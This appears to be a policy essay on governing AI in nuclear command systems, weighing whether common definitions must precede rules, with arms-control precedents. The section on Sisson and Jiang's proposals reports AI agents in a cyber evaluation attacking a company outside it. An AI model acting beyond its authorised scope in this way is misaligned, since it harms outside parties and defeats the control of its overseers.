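Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the American vote with a wider hostility to international rules on AI. The evidence is the American response to a second resolution, on military AI in general, which the United States said risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, as Bjertén and Varella (2025) point out in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*. Only Russia and North Korea opposed that 2024 resolution in committee,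 according to UN Press's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Klare's explanation is plausible for the United States but does not fit the United Kingdom or France, which neither opposed the general resolution in 2025 nor abstained on it.

Russia's objection bears most directly on whether common understandings must come first. According to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the initiative premature because states had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control". Without agreed basic language, he said, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. Russia also wanted to discuss the subject mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of strategic stability as a whole.

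The resolution's third paragraph asks for what Russia said was missing, stressing an urgent need to develop "common understandings" and confidence-building measures. Russia could reply that the first paragraph demands human control before anyone has defined it, and that the Assembly is the wrong place to negotiate the definition. That reply has some support in Russia's comments to the UN on military AI, where it described several ways for people to exercise control but rejected phrases such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not clearly define them.

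A less charitable reading is that Russia is stalling, since a government that refuses commitments until everyone agrees on the terms can postpone them indefinitely by withholding its own agreement. The vote is consistent with both readings. Better evidence would be whether Russia offers its own definitions in a forum it considers suitable, and whether it accepts a commitment once others adopt those definitions.

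India shared part of Russia's complaint but drew a milder conclusion. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that AI in NC3 needs more deliberation, including about concepts on which states lack a common understanding. He also said that AI might improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India also declared that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise about its own conduct was very general, but India made it while the terms remained unsettled, which weakens Russia's claim that every commitment has to wait.

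The other four states' reasons are harder to establish. Reaching Critical Will lists China and Pakistan among the states that explained their votes on this resolution but does not summarise what they said. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

Mexico's compromises on the draft did not persuade any of these governments to support it. Egypt complained that Mexico had given up a considerable part of the draft's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". A more demanding text would probably have lost some of the 118 votes without gaining any from states that have nuclear weapons.

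Switzerland had a more technical objection to one paragraph of the preamble, which warns that malfunction, intrusion and biased training data could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. It abstained on the paragraph because the text seemed to mix general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The criticism is partly fair. Intruders threatened military computers long before those computers ran AI, and in the accidents described earlier an error still had to get past people. The objection also shows that states which want the same outcome can disagree about how AI fails.

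### From Spain to the autumn session

Governments returned to the subject several times in 2026, usually in separate statements. Another military AI summit took place in Spain, but the Arms Control Association's July survey includes no new nuclear wording from it and still quotes the 2024 Blueprint.

The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), but it prompted nuclear-weapon states to put their positions in writing. France's national report referred to the 2022 pledge. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. This wording is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers more than the decision to use the weapons. It may also be weaker, because human judgement can be decisive even when software contributes a great deal to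 a decision.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states also consulted one another during the year. By July, the Arms Control Association could find no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce human control.

After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The incident channel could help with nuclear risk if officials used it to ask about an intrusion into a warning network. The different names suggest that the two governments still have much work to do on terms, since a dialogue about superintelligence could leave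 out the ordinary classifiers and language models that armed forces already use.

India spoke again at the UN on 19 October 2026. News India Times (2026) quotes the Indian parliamentarian Manish Tewari as saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". His wording is close to the Biden–Xi statement. In February, India's foreign secretary had told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. India may not have intended any difference, but the February wording, read literally, is broader, because it could include decisions to raise alert levels or to join warheads to missiles. India is thought to keep many of its warheads in storage, so those decisions would begin the preparations for using them.

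Resolution 80/23 had put the subject on that autumn's agenda, but an agenda item does not require a new resolution. Press accounts of the session cover India's speech and a vote on Japan's annual disarmament resolution, which the committee approved by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. They do not show whether states also voted on a follow-up to resolution 80/23.

### Shenzhen and the ban treaty conference

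On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. That day, Trump and Xi both spoke about reducing the danger of nuclear war and, separately, discussed AI with each other.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Trump as saying that the three countries were well placed to discuss cutting nuclear arsenals and reducing the risk that anyone would use them. Xi repeated the formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and Putin spoke of a joint responsibility for peace. The report gives no text of a three-way declaration, and none of the remarks it quotes mentions AI in nuclear command.

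Trump and Xi's discussion of AI is known from one account on each side. According to Rediff (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's word for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

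Rediff cites no joint text, and the two versions differ too much to reconstruct one. Bessent described an agreement about military decisions, while Xinhua reported a proposal by Xi about AI in general. Neither quotation mentions nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is a major military action, so Bessent's version would cover it, but less firmly than the Lima statement, because a person can be "involved" in a decision that software makes without controlling it. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so it would be a mistake to read his words like a treaty.

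If "SI" meant only systems more capable than people, the agreement would also leave out almost every use of AI described so far, including the fixed rules that identify missile launches. Rediff's explanation of the term makes this reading unlikely, though a written text could have ruled it out.

Two weeks later, states without nuclear weapons made the strongest appeal of the year. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu, describes the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. At the conference, 75 states called on them to keep their weapons entirely under human control and warned of the dangers of adding AI and other new technologies to nuclear command.

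The declaration requires nothing new of its supporters, because the treaty already forbids its parties to have nuclear weapons. It can affect nuclear command only by putting pressure on governments that reject the treaty. The United States, Britain and France had objected to mentions of the treaty in other resolutions in 2025, so they may find human control harder to accept when it is linked to the treaty. Separating the two would also have a drawback for the 75 states, because a pledge about safer command could make nuclear weapons look more acceptable. Resolution 80/23 guards against this by stating that measures to reduce nuclear risk cannot replace disarmament.

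### Where the wording overlaps

Seven nuclear-armed states have made statements that require a human role in decisions about nuclear weapons, but they describe that role differently. India wants humans to take the decision, Russia refers to a decisive role for human judgement, and China's November 2025 white paper calls for humans to bear "ultimate responsibility". Responsibility in this sense means answering for a decision, and a leader could bear it fully after approving a recommendation that nobody had been able to check.

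China's paper also gives preventing unauthorised actions as a purpose of human control. A false alarm could lead authorised people to order a launch, so controls designed only to prevent unauthorised actions could leave the main route to accidental war open.

The statements overlap less on the information used to make nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have accepted wording that covers it, and the Arms Control Association quotes nothing equivalent from China or India. Russia's reference to the whole field of nuclear weapons could include warning and intelligence, but it does not mention them. The American statements are the only ones in the first table that expressly cover ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

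The quoted national pledges do not define AI, so a government could exempt its missile-warning software by calling it ordinary automation. They do not specify when a leader must make the decision, so a leader could give an order in advance to an automatic system. They also include no way for other states to check whether a government is keeping its pledge.

A state's silence on these matters is not evidence of what it does. China, for example, may have people checking every warning its software produces, but removing them would not clearly break any public promise it has made.

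## The argument that common understandings must come first

In 2025, Russia's delegate told the UN that commitments on AI in nuclear command were premature while states disagreed about what the terms meant. That could be an excuse for delay, but researchers with no obvious motive to stall make a similar argument. In the SIPRI study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) conclude that the lack of shared understanding continues to hinder norms and standards in this field. Others think governments could ban the most dangerous uses now, or that any government could restrain itself without waiting for an agreement.

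### Four things states might share

States could share a vocabulary, a technical understanding of what systems do and how they fail, a ranking of dangerous uses, or knowledge of how the other side will interpret an incident. They can have one of these without the others. Suppose one state sends an AI agent to gather intelligence, the agent enters a rival's military network, and the rival's defensive software responds by disconnecting a warning radar.

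| What states might share | The question in this incident | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Is the software "AI", and is the radar part of NC3? | Two unofficial glossaries, one American and one Chinese |
| Technical picture | How often does such software disconnect a radar needlessly, and can anyone find out why? | Published research, but no agreed test |
| Ranking of dangers | Is this worse than a language model drafting options for a strike? | Broad agreement that a person must make the launch decision |
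| Knowledge of how the other side reads an incident | Will leaders take the radar's silence for the start of an attack? | Hotlines, and a US–Chinese incident channel announced in September 2026 |

A ban depends mainly on shared vocabulary, because each party has to know what it has given up. A standard also requires a shared technical understanding, since nobody can set a maximum failure rate without agreeing on what counts as a failure. A ranking of risks helps governments decide what to negotiate first. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, has proposed building one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing supports the idea in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, because the technical discussion involved could reduce misunderstanding between the United States and China.

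Knowing how a rival reads incidents is less useful for drafting rules, but it matters most in the minutes after the radar goes silent. It is also the hardest of the four to share. Governments can discuss published research on how classifiers fail without revealing anything about their own classifiers. But if a state said that an unexplained radar outage would not alarm it, it might encourage a rival to cause one.

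### What specialists had to settle first

The *Q&A* (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, describes a workshop IST held earlier that year. Experts from government, the military, industry, universities and civil society worked through scenarios about how new AI in NC3 might affect deterrence over the following five years. To do that, they had to agree on what NC3 is, how it ensures that only authorised people can use nuclear weapons, and which of its systems already contain AI or could. The primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, cited earlier for the American rules on missile warning, began as a background paper for the workshop.

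On 27 February 2025, 30 specialists met for a day in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), one panel dealt with definitions of AI and NC3. The participants knew of no process or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3, or for comparing it with changes that would gain decision time without AI. They also noted that four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had made statements about human control, but that there was no agreed account of what it means in practice. The federation recommended that talks with other nuclear powers begin with confidence-building measures and shared terminology before moving to more ambitious agreements.

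Even that publication uses "AI" in two senses. In the summary of the discussion, AI includes systems that follow fixed rules, which the United States already uses to combine data for early warning. In a background paper for the same meeting, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson of FAS write that in NC3 the term generally refers to systems that learn from data rather than follow fixed rules. The United States would immediately violate a ban on AI in NC3 that used the broad definition, but might already comply with one that used the narrow definition.

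The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a larger meeting, with more than 60 people, on 10 February 2026. Participants told the organisers that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often do not understand how nuclear forces operate. Several called this a translation problem, according to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The group sorted the possible uses of AI into eight categories, from weapons research to directing forces, and judged that their risks differed greatly. It advised specifying the system, the nuclear function and the human role before judging the danger.

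The 2026 participants did not want everything to wait for this work. FAS's policy options included red lines for the most dangerous uses, alongside shared terminology and better testing. FAS also suggested building norms gradually instead of waiting for one comprehensive institution. It offered these options for discussion and did not claim that the participants had endorsed them.

None of these meetings was a negotiation between rivals. If specialists who work in the same country need a primer or a panel before they can discuss NC3, American and Chinese officials will probably need more. One background paper did give the IST participants enough to begin, but it describes the American system from public sources, and negotiators would have to discuss at least two partly secret systems.

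### The argument in five premises

The case for common understandings first can be set out as follows:

1. A rule works only if the parties apply its terms alike.
2. Nuclear-armed states do not yet do so for AI in NC3.
3. The danger of a use depends on its function and on time pressure, so a rule about "AI" as such misses its target.
4. No agreed test can show whether a system is safe enough.
5. Secrecy hides whether a state is complying.

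If all five are true, negotiating standards or controls now would produce texts that each government could interpret as it liked.

### Whether the terms have to match

Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the main reason for the first premise. He fears that China and the United States could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Each would then believe it was keeping the promise and the other was cheating, which might be worse than having no promise.

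An earlier US–Chinese pledge, on hacking for commercial advantage, had this problem. It depended on the hacker's "intent", and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* points out that neither side trusts the other to judge that. This supports the premise but weakens the case for a glossary as the remedy, because the two governments could have agreed on a definition of "intent" and still accused each other of breaking the pledge.

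Many governments accept imprecise rules anyway. Switzerland voted for the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command while complaining that it was not concrete enough. A vague rule can still work for the cases in which the parties apply its terms alike, even if they disagree about others. For example, software that launches missiles with no human order would violate every pledge compared earlier. The first premise is therefore too strong. But most of the AI now entering military systems filters, predicts and drafts, and the parties are likely to disagree about how a rule applies to these uses.

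Good evidence supports the second premise. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" mainly refers to the software for command and control, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, deciding and managing forces. A promise to keep neural networks out of NC3 could therefore cover American warning satellites but not Chinese ones. States also differ on whether "human control" requires a person in the loop or allows a person on the loop.

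American specialists do not even agree on how many systems NC3 contains. Mishra puts the number at about 204, and the 2025 FAS publication refers to both "over 200" and "over 250". States could ban automatic launch without an exact count, but they would need a list of systems for an agreement that applied to all of them.

Experts have been working on the vocabulary since 2019, when Brookings and Tsinghua University began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which participants do not speak for their governments. According to Brookings (2025), the participants realised early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other. The result is a pair of parallel glossaries, one by each team, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The teams published them in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one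 more in January 2026.

Parallel glossaries record differences without removing them. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the American and Chinese sides had not finalised an agreed glossary, and that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control" while the American team's terms did not include it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

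The same dialogue also provides the best evidence against putting vocabulary first. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the two teams had not yet defined their terms, and had only identified the need for a glossary, when they agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi later endorsed that agreement in Lima.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the experts agreed easily because they chose the simplest case. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025) points out that the Lima statement does not cover AI within NC3. No comparable agreement exists on AI in warning or planning, where the two countries' definitions differ most.

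### Function, testing and secrecy

Officers and researchers who disagree about much else tend to accept the third premise. Participants in the 2025 FAS roundtable worried more about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about those people could check without time pressure. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, made a related point to members of Congress in September 2026. He urged them to look beyond how autonomous a system is and also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

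Some researchers already write about narrower categories than "AI". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), for example, is about weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and warns that they may be unreliable in unfamiliar environments and lead to unanticipated escalation.

Specialists still rank the same function differently. The 2025 FAS participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, while Mishra lists strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting as the three functions where AI is likely to create the most risk. Much of the difference comes from the technology they have in mind, since the FAS group was discussing fixed rules and Mishra is concerned with newer AI. This supports the premise, because "AI in early warning" is still too broad a category to rank.

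A rule based on function also has a weakness, because software can move from one function to another, especially when as many outside networks feed into NC3 as Shanahan describes. An office might buy a program to summarise maintenance reports and later use it to summarise intelligence. The 2026 FAS options include a partial remedy, under which agencies could require a new review, tests and authorisation before a support tool takes on a more sensitive function. A government can do this internally, but its rivals could not see that it had.

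Mishra states the fourth premise directly when she says that the United States, China and Russia have not agreed on how to test the robustness of algorithms in critical and sensitive systems. In a background paper for the 2026 roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains why agreeing on a test is harder for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can use physics to define in advance how much enriched uranium or plutonium is significant. The danger of an AI system depends on its data, training and design as well as on computing power, so no single quantity can serve as a similar threshold.

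Negotiators can ban a use of AI without testing how well the system performs, just as the owners of the flats could forbid automatic sprinklers without measuring false alarms. Negotiators who do want a standard would also have something to start from. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that commercial AI has partly public standards and testing practices, which an agreement could refer to more easily than to classified programmes. The 2026 FAS participants were less optimistic, describing models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a good result on a civilian test would be little evidence of how well a model would handle missile warning. The fourth premise is a strong argument against negotiating a safety standard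 now, but a weak one against prohibiting specific uses.

The fifth premise, about secrecy, is true but does not support the conclusion. Mishra says there is little understanding of how adversaries are integrating AI, and the 2025 FAS participants feared that states would assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected its warning system to an automatic launch. Common understandings do not solve this problem, because two governments could agree on every definition and still be unable to inspect each other's software. Waiting ten years would not make the software less secret either.

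Shared understandings could still reduce how much each side has to guess. A state can explain, without sharing code, what kinds of software it uses in its warning systems and what a person has to do before a warning reaches its leaders. Its rivals might not believe the explanation, but without one they have to guess based on what they fear.

### Sisson and Jiang's proposals

In September 2026, Sisson and Jiang published joint proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and they wrote ahead of planned government talks on AI and a meeting between Trump and Xi. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes what each of them wants.

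Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to determine whether its rival's government had ordered the operation.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He asks the two governments to agree on one definition of "meaningful human control" so that these limits mean the same thing to both.

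His third proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He describes a case in which one country's defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. The first government could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

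The option of saying "under investigation" would matter in a case like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI took a week to trace to its own agents.

Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies doubts that China would use such a line in time. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon incident in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short holding message that duty officers could send without further approval, but Chinese leaders would have to delegate a little authority to those officers.

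The July attack also shows why Sisson's rule would need careful wording. People at OpenAI started a cyber evaluation, and the agents then attacked a company outside the evaluation. If a military agent did the same to a rival's nuclear network, the agent's government could say that a human had initiated the operation, or that nobody had initiated the attack. A better rule would name the target and require a person to approve each attack on it, even if someone had already approved a wider operation.

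A single definition of meaningful human control would have to settle similar questions. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing in Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. The two governments Jiang discusses would have to decide whether such a person counts as in control, and the answer might depend on how many systems the person supervises and how many seconds the person has for each decision.

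Reuters reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. China's position leaves some room for an agreement, since its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said at the UN in June that people should keep control of weapons. There is also a practical mismatch, because the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI in China, while several agencies share the responsibility in Washington.

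Sisson and Jiang propose red lines, a shared definition and an incident channel together, rather than putting common understandings first. The most important red lines could take effect before the definition is finished, because both governments can already tell, at least for their own forces, whether a person ordered an attack on a nuclear command system.

### A moratorium now

In a European Leadership Network commentary written for a 2023 NPT preparatory meeting, Alice Saltini, who co-wrote the IST primer, called for a moratorium on integrating neural networks into critical NC3 systems. She proposed stopping first and working out the details during the moratorium. Ideally all nine nuclear-armed states would join, but she thought at least the five recognised by the NPT should begin discussing it.

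She illustrates the danger with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning system, though trained on synthetic data, has correctly detected every previous test launch. Then it reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles that do not exist. An operator has no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack. Nobody can later establish why the system made the mistake.

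Saltini gives four technical reasons for a moratorium. People cannot follow how a neural network reaches its output. That output can include, with high confidence, things that are not there. An adversary can corrupt the training data or design inputs that fool the finished system. There is too little real data on nuclear attacks for training. She would keep the moratorium until states had established robust criteria for deployment, or until the models became substantially easier to interpret and more reliable.

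Her proposal avoids much of the trouble with vocabulary because "neural network" is a far more precise term than "AI" and excludes the fixed rules already used in missile warning. A moratorium can also begin without an agreed safety test. She cites as a precedent the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, during which the United States developed other ways to study its warheads and came to support a test ban treaty.

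The word "critical" causes more difficulty. If a neural network on a conventional satellite labels a track and sends it to a nuclear warning centre, a government could say that the network is outside NC3 and that the moratorium does not apply. Chinese satellites reportedly already carry trained classifiers, so China might have to remove equipment or argue for an exemption. Compliance would also be much harder to check than with a nuclear test ban, because software produces no seismic signal.

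States could start the moratorium without technical agreement, but they would need it to end the moratorium. If one state declared that its models had become reliable enough, the others would need some way to judge the claim. Saltini sees this as a reason to hold talks during the pause. A sceptic could reply that states with no agreed criteria would leave as soon as they saw an advantage.

Saltini's diplomatic route has become harder because the 2026 NPT review conference ended without consensus. She had hoped that talks before it would lead the five states to recognise the risks of neural networks. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) also goes beyond the question of whether to have a person in the loop, and argues that barring AI from launching weapons is not enough. Saltini's work on the IST primer is consistent with her call for a moratorium, since someone can want a better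 shared understanding of NC3 and still think it unwise to install neural networks in the meantime.

### A simple ban, or restraint without agreement

Supporters of a simple prohibition would ban the clearest danger first and argue about the rest later. The State Department official Paul Dean took a similar approach when he invited China and Russia to join the pledge on human control without first asking for agreed definitions, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have not yet made formal commitments to renounce it. Governments would give up little by turning these disavowals into a binding ban, because none is known to want such a system.

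The main objection is that a ban on something nobody plans to do may reassure people without making them safer, and leaders could treat it as the end of the matter. China and the United States have had the Lima statement since November 2024, yet as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association could find no talks on implementing human control. This suggests that a harder agreement will not automatically follow an easy one, though one example does not prove that the easy agreement blocks the harder one, especially since the American government changed two months after Lima.

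The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, wants wider restrictions on military AI written into law. It argues that neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley should set the limits on its own, and it urges Congress to build on Elissa Slotkin's proposal for oversight of AI in military operations. Congress does not need China to accept its definitions, so it can legislate while diplomats are still negotiating.

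A single state can go further in restraining itself. Guerra's *Modernizing Arms Control* (2025) calls writing human oversight into American law "essential but insufficient" and combines it with other measures. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* sets out five principles, beginning with meaningful human control, that a country could apply to its own forces. The 2026 FAS options add a role for companies, which could refuse to let anyone use their models for nuclear launch authority.

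These measures do not depend on most of the five premises. A government can write its own definitions, test its own systems and inspect its own secret programmes. It also benefits even if no rival does the same, because a false alarm in the American warning system endangers the United States whatever software China uses. The 2025 FAS participants raised this point when they asked whether anything China did should significantly change the American analysis of AI in nuclear systems.

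A state that limits its military use of AI without waiting for its rivals probably does not put itself at a disadvantage in missile warning. For conventional war this is less clear, since a state that makes its officers check every recommendation may be slower than an enemy that does not. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy institute cep, argues that Western reforms based on meaningful human control make strategic sense only alongside verifiable international commitments. That objection is strong where speed wins battles, but much weaker where the main effect of speed is to shorten a president's decision time. In both cases, a rival that cannot see unilateral restraint may still prepare for the worst.

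### If the obstacle is interest

All these positions assume that governments would accept limits if they understood the danger or found the right wording. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, the political scientist Justin Canfil offers a less hopeful explanation, based on data on agreements since 1850. He finds that restricting a technology in advance is politically attractive only to unusually far-sighted states that have reason to think their early lead will not last. On this view, a government that expects to stay ahead will refuse limits even if it understands every term in them. Trump's warning about giving China an advantage is consistent with this.

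The unofficial US–Chinese dialogue suggests a limited exception. Its organisers say in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, has sustained it, because both governments recognise that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation. Even a state that expects to win a technological race gains nothing from a war started by a faulty radar. Agreements about incidents may therefore be easier to reach than agreements about capabilities, whichever definitions come first.

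### What waiting costs

In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described a "narrow but valuable window" for setting terms, because much of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) was too old to run modern AI. Participants at its second roundtable, in February 2026, stressed that AI was already in parts of NC3. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to conventional and nuclear command.

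Other military networks are changing faster. The US Army's cyber command began developing AI agents for a handful of jobs in April 2026, and by October it had extended the work to every role in a cyber protection team, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the agents support missions to run, defend or attack networks. A person still checks all their work, but Eubank plans to give them more autonomy as they prove reliable, and his headquarters reviews what they may do alone "daily and weekly". By comparison, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams added ten terms to their glossaries in the 17 months after publishing them.

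Sisson and Jiang want to keep systems like these agents from attacking nuclear command, though the agents are not part of it. Eubank's staff are in effect deciding what human control means, one task at a time, with no foreign government involved. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the same conference that potential fears should not stop the service from fully embracing the technology.

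Waiting can also be sensible. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that with new technologies it is often better to see where problems arise than to rush into rules. He is writing about civilian AI laws, where regulators can learn from small failures and correct them. Nuclear command has small failures too, such as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but the most informative failure would be a war. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* describes the risk of waiting, which is that by the time people know enough about a technology to govern it well, it may be too entrenched to change.

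Perry World House thinks the pace of change matters less than many people assume. Militaries absorb technology slowly, so an agreement made now would govern systems that keep changing for years rather than months. This weakens the claims that any rule would quickly become obsolete and that, at least in nuclear command itself, a year spent on definitions would be a fatal delay.

Waiting for common understandings before adopting a rule is the better choice only if an early rule would prevent or seriously delay a better one. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds the same risk every year, that a rough rule adopted today would remove 60 per cent of it, and that five years of work on common understandings would produce a rule that removed 90 per cent. Over ten years, the rough rule would remove six years' worth of risk and the later rule 4.5. The two would be equal at 15 years, and over 20 years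 the rough rule would remove 12 years' worth and the later rule 13.5. But if states adopted the rough rule now and replaced it with the better one after five years, they would remove 7.5 years' worth over ten years and 16.5 over 20, more than under either alternative.

An early rule could set back common understandings if governments used it to claim that the problem was solved, or if disputes over its wording destroyed the trust needed for further talks. It could also help by giving officials a reason to keep meeting and real cases to discuss. China and the United States could try such a rule in the government dialogue on AI that they agreed to start in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

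Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising and set some near-term goals. The American and Chinese glossary teams could contribute by moving from defining words to judging cases. Each team would separately review a list of invented situations, such as the disconnected radar or an officer approving a recommendation every ten seconds, and record whether a person was in control. Governments could adopt a rule at once for the cases on which the teams agreed, and negotiators would know from the remaining cases which words to work on. Because the situations are invented, neither side would have to describe a real system.

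## What earlier arms control shows about agreeing terms first

Long before AI was a concern, diplomats had to choose between rough rules now and better-defined ones later. Their record offers a test of the claim that common understandings must come first. But an agreement on terms that preceded a treaty is weak evidence for that claim, because the politics of the time often explains the treaty just as well.

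### Detecting nuclear tests

In 1958, before promising to stop nuclear testing, the United States wanted to know whether anyone could detect a secret test. Scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They judged what instruments could do and left the question of a ban to their governments. They agreed that 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships could detect explosions as small as a few kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). They also agreed that each year, between 20 and 100 earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion would produce signals that nobody could distinguish from a test without visiting the site.

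The next day, President Eisenhower offered to open treaty talks and suspend American tests for a year. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961. The experts' report gave Eisenhower grounds for the offer, but public alarm about fallout also pushed him towards it.

The shared technical understanding lasted less than five months. American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that far more earthquakes would look like explosions than the experts had estimated. When American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, their Soviet counterparts refused to reopen a report that both sides had accepted. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity could produce a signal as weak as that of a bomb 300 times smaller. A second meeting of experts,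 late in 1959, ended in open disagreement. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three, and no one could use seismology to determine which number was right.

The governments finally reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, the issue they could not resolve. They negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks in July 1963. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. The technical work had helped to show where a rule was feasible, even though the experts no longer agreed on everything.

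In 1976, an international group of seismologists began designing a worldwide monitoring network. Twenty years later, negotiators drew heavily on the group's work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This is good evidence that patient groundwork saves time once governments want a rule. But groundwork cannot create that political will, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

### When is a missile new?

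The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union show how leaving a term undefined can lead to disputes. Their first agreement on offensive missiles, signed in 1972, barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation put its own definition on record, but it did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviets soon deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced, and many Americans called this cheating.

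SALT II, signed in June 1979, defined a heavy missile as any with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the SS-19. The negotiators could agree on this definition because they had spent seven years under a rule that did not define "heavy".

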